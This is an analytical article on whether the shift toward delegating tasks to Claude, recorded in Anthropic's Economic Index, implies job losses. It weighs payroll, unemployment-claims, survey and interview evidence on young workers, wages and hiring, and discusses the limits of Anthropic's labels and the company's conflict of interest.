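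Iscenko and colleagues' contrast between routine and non-routine work is more reliable than any comparison between companies, because they applied the same labels to both kinds of work. Work made up 14% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode, against 46% on Claude.ai in November 2025. The two companies' classifiers may disagree about borderline cases, but that would not easily explain a threefold gap, so Claude.ai probably attracts more people who are working. Use of both companies' AI products rises with national wealth. Iscenko and colleagues found that 1% more GDP per head went with 0.9% more use of Google's products, close to the 0.7% that Anthropic found for Claude.

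## What does the shift say about people losing work?

The shift toward delegation does not show that anyone lost a job. To get from one to the other, someone would have to argue that:

1. people delegate more to Claude;
2. the delegated tasks are ones that people used to be paid to do;
3. employers therefore need fewer hours of human work;
4. employment or pay falls as a result.

Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. Payroll data show young workers falling behind in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate, but that decline began before the 2025 shift, and economists disagree about its cause.

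Some press coverage drew conclusions about jobs directly from the usage data. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that three-quarters of companies working with Claude use it for "full task delegation". The figure behind this claim, 77%, is a share of API transcripts, not of companies.

### Shares and amounts

The growth in delegation was probably smaller than Anthropic first reported, and part of it had reversed by November 2025. But even a large rise in the automation share wouldn't mean people were collaborating with Claude less. Suppose users had 100 conversations in January and 200 in August. Augmentation falls from 56% to 47% of the total, but the number of augmentative conversations rises from 56 to 94, while automated conversations rise from 41 to 98.

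By the same arithmetic, the November reversal is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of automated conversations could have risen even as their share fell. If use grew again, from 200 conversations to 250, a 45% share would mean about 112 automated conversations, up from 98. Anthropic sampled a million conversations in each of August and November, regardless of total use, so the samples show the mix of use but not the amount. The effect on employment depends more on how much paid work Claude takes over than on whether automation is more common than augmentation.

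### Was it someone's job?

Fewer than half of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 were for work. Even when a work conversation matches a job task, that doesn't necessarily mean Claude replaced anyone's labor. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic contrasts data entry clerks, whose manual work Claude probably does replace, with teachers. A conversation may match the task of giving a lecture, but the teacher still has to deliver it in class.

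Some of the work delegated to AI is work that nobody would otherwise have been paid to do. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's interviews with companies, describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but used AI to build a tool that monitors filtration rates. This would probably count as programming in the Index, but a programmer lost work only if the plant would otherwise have hired one.

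In a survey of Claude users that Anthropic published in June 2026, 27% reported saving money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The people who lose that income are outside the conversation, and the user may be asking for purely personal reasons.

### Do employers then need fewer people?

If AI halves the time a translation takes, a company that orders the same number of translations needs half as many hours of translators' work. If lower prices lead it to order three times as many, it needs more hours than before. So the effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy when work gets cheaper.

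Whether people lose work also depends on the tasks that AI can't do. Anthropic's January report cites the economists Gans and Goldfarb (2026), who argue that automating part of a job can raise labor income because the remaining tasks become bottlenecks and gain value. Suppose a property appraiser spends half the day inspecting houses and half writing reports. If AI writes the reports, the appraiser can inspect twice as many houses a day. This protection ends once AI can do the whole job. It is also weaker if nobody wants more appraisals, since half as many appraisers could then do all the work.

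The effect on workers also depends on which tasks remain. Anthropic estimates that the tasks people bring to Claude require 14.4 years of education on average, compared with 13.2 for tasks in the whole economy. If those tasks were automated, travel agents would lose itinerary planning and keep ticketing and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. Under a framework by the economists Autor and Thompson, wages might fall and employment rise for travel agents, because more people could do the simpler job that remained. For property managers, wages might rise and employment fall. Anthropic warns that years of education are only a rough stand-in for the expertise in that framework, but the example shows why employment and pay should be examined separately.

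In September 2025, Appel and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the rise in directive use. If better models are automating more tasks, the people who do those tasks are at greater risk of displacement. If users are learning to delegate, the workers who adapt best may see more demand and higher wages, while others face disruption.

The later finding that experienced users delegate less counts against the explanation that people delegate more as they learn to use Claude, but it doesn't show that workers are being displaced. Knowing why people delegate more also wouldn't tell us who gains from it, because better models can raise the value of the tasks that remain, and a worker who learns to delegate well may make a colleague unnecessary.

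### Young workers in payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, linked the Index's labels to records from ADP, a US payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

The study found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, based on what language models could in theory do.

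Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to its starting level, it ended about 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and separations did not increase.

To see whether the type of AI use matters, Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored each occupation on three things from the Index: how automated its Claude use is, how augmentative it is, and how much use there is overall. They then estimated how employment growth varied with each score while holding the other two constant. The table gives the difference in growth, in percentage points, that goes with a score one standard deviation higher:

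| Age | More automation | More augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50+ | −0.6 | +1.5 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

These estimates use the Index's March 2025 labels. With labels from three later releases, the automation figure for the youngest group is −8.4.

This is good evidence that the labels measure something relevant to jobs. But the analysis compares occupations with one another and doesn't follow the shift over time. The labels Anthropic published in March 2025, before automation's reported rise, give a slightly stronger result than the later ones, so the finding doesn't depend on automation having overtaken augmentation.

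The analysis also does not show that delegation caused the decline. The employment figures start two years before the first Index data. Occupations in which people delegate a lot to Claude may share other features, such as routine junior work that employers had separate reasons to cut.

Education is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. In the sample that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use to check earlier trends, young workers' employment growth was about 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks this gap to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. If the pandemic harmed graduates' prospects for unrelated reasons, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect, but if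 AI mainly replaces knowledge taught in college, controlling for education removes part of that effect.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. For 2022 to 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations.

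Figures from different versions of the paper are easy to confuse. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, reported a relative decline of 16% after controlling for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure doesn't control for those shocks, and the comparable figure for July 2025, also without that control, is 15%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in their 2026 summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that the estimates with firm controls have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

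### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation and state. It finds that risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. The pattern held when exposure was measured with data on actual Claude use.

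They point to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Without interest rates in the model, exposed occupations appear to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. Once the model allows interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the ChatGPT effect is no longer significant.

Unemployment claims miss many of the people in the payroll study, because graduates who have never had a job usually can't claim. So Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and these gaps also opened before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses covered more of the work that language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, which is hard to explain if AI had made their skills worthless.

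Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered the interest-rate argument in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accept that rates affect overall employment but doubt that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the August revision, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. That measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

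Their reply on timing is stronger. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations. The gap for young workers then kept widening through June 2026, even after interest rates started to fall.

Both sides may be partly right. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom can explain a decline that began in early 2022, but they are a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still growing four years later. AI is a plausible cause of the later decline, though remote work and pandemic schooling could also have lasting effects on young workers.

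### Unemployment and pay

In March 2026, Anthropic tested its own measure of exposure against the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The measure reflects how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude on the job, giving full weight to tasks with fully automated use and half weight to augmentative use. Computer programmers have the highest exposure, with 75% of their work covered, while 30% of workers have no coverage.

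Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those who had no exposure, and found no significant difference in how their unemployment rates had changed since ChatGPT's release. The test could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point, which is enough to reveal a white-collar recession, but it could miss a smaller effect. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that Anthropic calls "just barely" significant. It found no such fall for older workers.

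The half weight for augmentation is an assumption, not an estimate. If users switch from iterating on a task to delegating it, the occupation's measured exposure rises whether or not any employer needs fewer people. The measure therefore can't be used to test whether delegation is worse for jobs than collaboration.

Anthropic also cites researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, who track the mix of occupations in the same household survey. They reason that a major restructuring by AI would change how many people work in each occupation, and as of October 2025 they had found nothing remarkable. This is useful evidence against a broad upheaval, but weaker evidence about new graduates, who could lose openings in an occupation without visibly changing its size.

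In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used Index data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but found no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with an effect on employment but little difference in base pay.

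The Apollo result is hard to attribute to AI. Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among low-paid service workers and no significant effect among top earners, but the workers most exposed to AI by Anthropic's measure earn 47% more than unexposed workers. Edlich and Slok's method removes changes that affect all occupations equally, but not other changes in low-paid work after the pandemic.

### The heaviest delegators are optimistic

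In its June 2026 survey, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their Claude sessions. People with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about AI's effect on all six aspects of work in the survey, including pay and job security. They were also more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable.

The survey doesn't show that delegating is good for workers. People who like AI may delegate more, and those who lost their jobs may have stopped using Claude. Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude.ai and got similar results, but length of use is a weak proxy for enthusiasm. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% of respondents were women. The survey also measured expectations, not what happened to anyone's job.

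Respondents worried more about others than about themselves. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as a reason. But more than a third of respondents put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. In earlier interviews, Anthropic found that early-career users were much more likely than senior ones to voice concern about displacement. The optimism of heavy delegators is therefore compatible with the payroll findings, because an experienced worker can gain from delegating tasks that a new graduate would have been hired to do.

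### Fewer openings, few layoffs

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives more direct evidence of employers' decisions. In 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, people described reduced hiring but few layoffs. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

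People who aren't on a company's payroll can also lose work. Huxiu reports that nine of the companies cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that contractors, especially offshore ones, were affected first. US payroll data would miss many of them.

Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so "two-thirds" is not an estimate for the whole economy. Managers may also be wrong about what caused their hiring decisions, or may prefer to credit AI. Similarly, MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) notes that companies were publicly blaming AI for job cuts in late 2025, but that it was too soon to tell how many AI had caused.

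Anthropic's own hiring fits the pattern. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions had become a smaller share of its technical hiring as AI agents spread through the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), citing a Guardian article, reports that the share has fallen from nearly 30% to 9% since March 2025. This is again a share, so Anthropic could have hired as many junior people as before if total hiring more than tripled.

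### Do the labels track what matters for jobs?

Two cases that Neely describes show how poorly the labels can match the effects on jobs. One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. This is automation in both the Index's sense and the economic sense. Another company decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could query databases themselves with AI's help. If those executives refine their queries with Claude over several turns, the Index counts the conversations as augmentation, even though the analysts' jobs disappear.

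Brynjolfsson and colleagues have objected to the word "augmentative" because, in growth economics, "labor-augmenting" is a formal term for technology that multiplies each worker's effective labor. They now write "complementary usage" instead. This avoids the clash of terms, but the new term is a stronger claim than the Index can support, because the Index's labels describe only how a user and Claude divide the work.

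### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic sells Claude, and it also collects the usage data, defines the categories and has Claude apply them. Its commercial interests could favor different findings. A high automation share suggests to businesses that Claude can do whole tasks, while few layoffs and optimistic users make the product easier to accept. The company doesn't simply play down the risk, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

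Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing.

Anthropic has published results that weaken its own headlines, including the reversal in November 2025 and the footnote disclosing that it changed its labeling model. The conflict of interest matters most for the survey and the interviews, where Anthropic chose whom to ask, wrote the questions and analyzed the answers. It matters less for the decline in young workers' employment, which ADP's payroll records would show without Anthropic's data, but linking that decline to automation still depends on Anthropic's labels.
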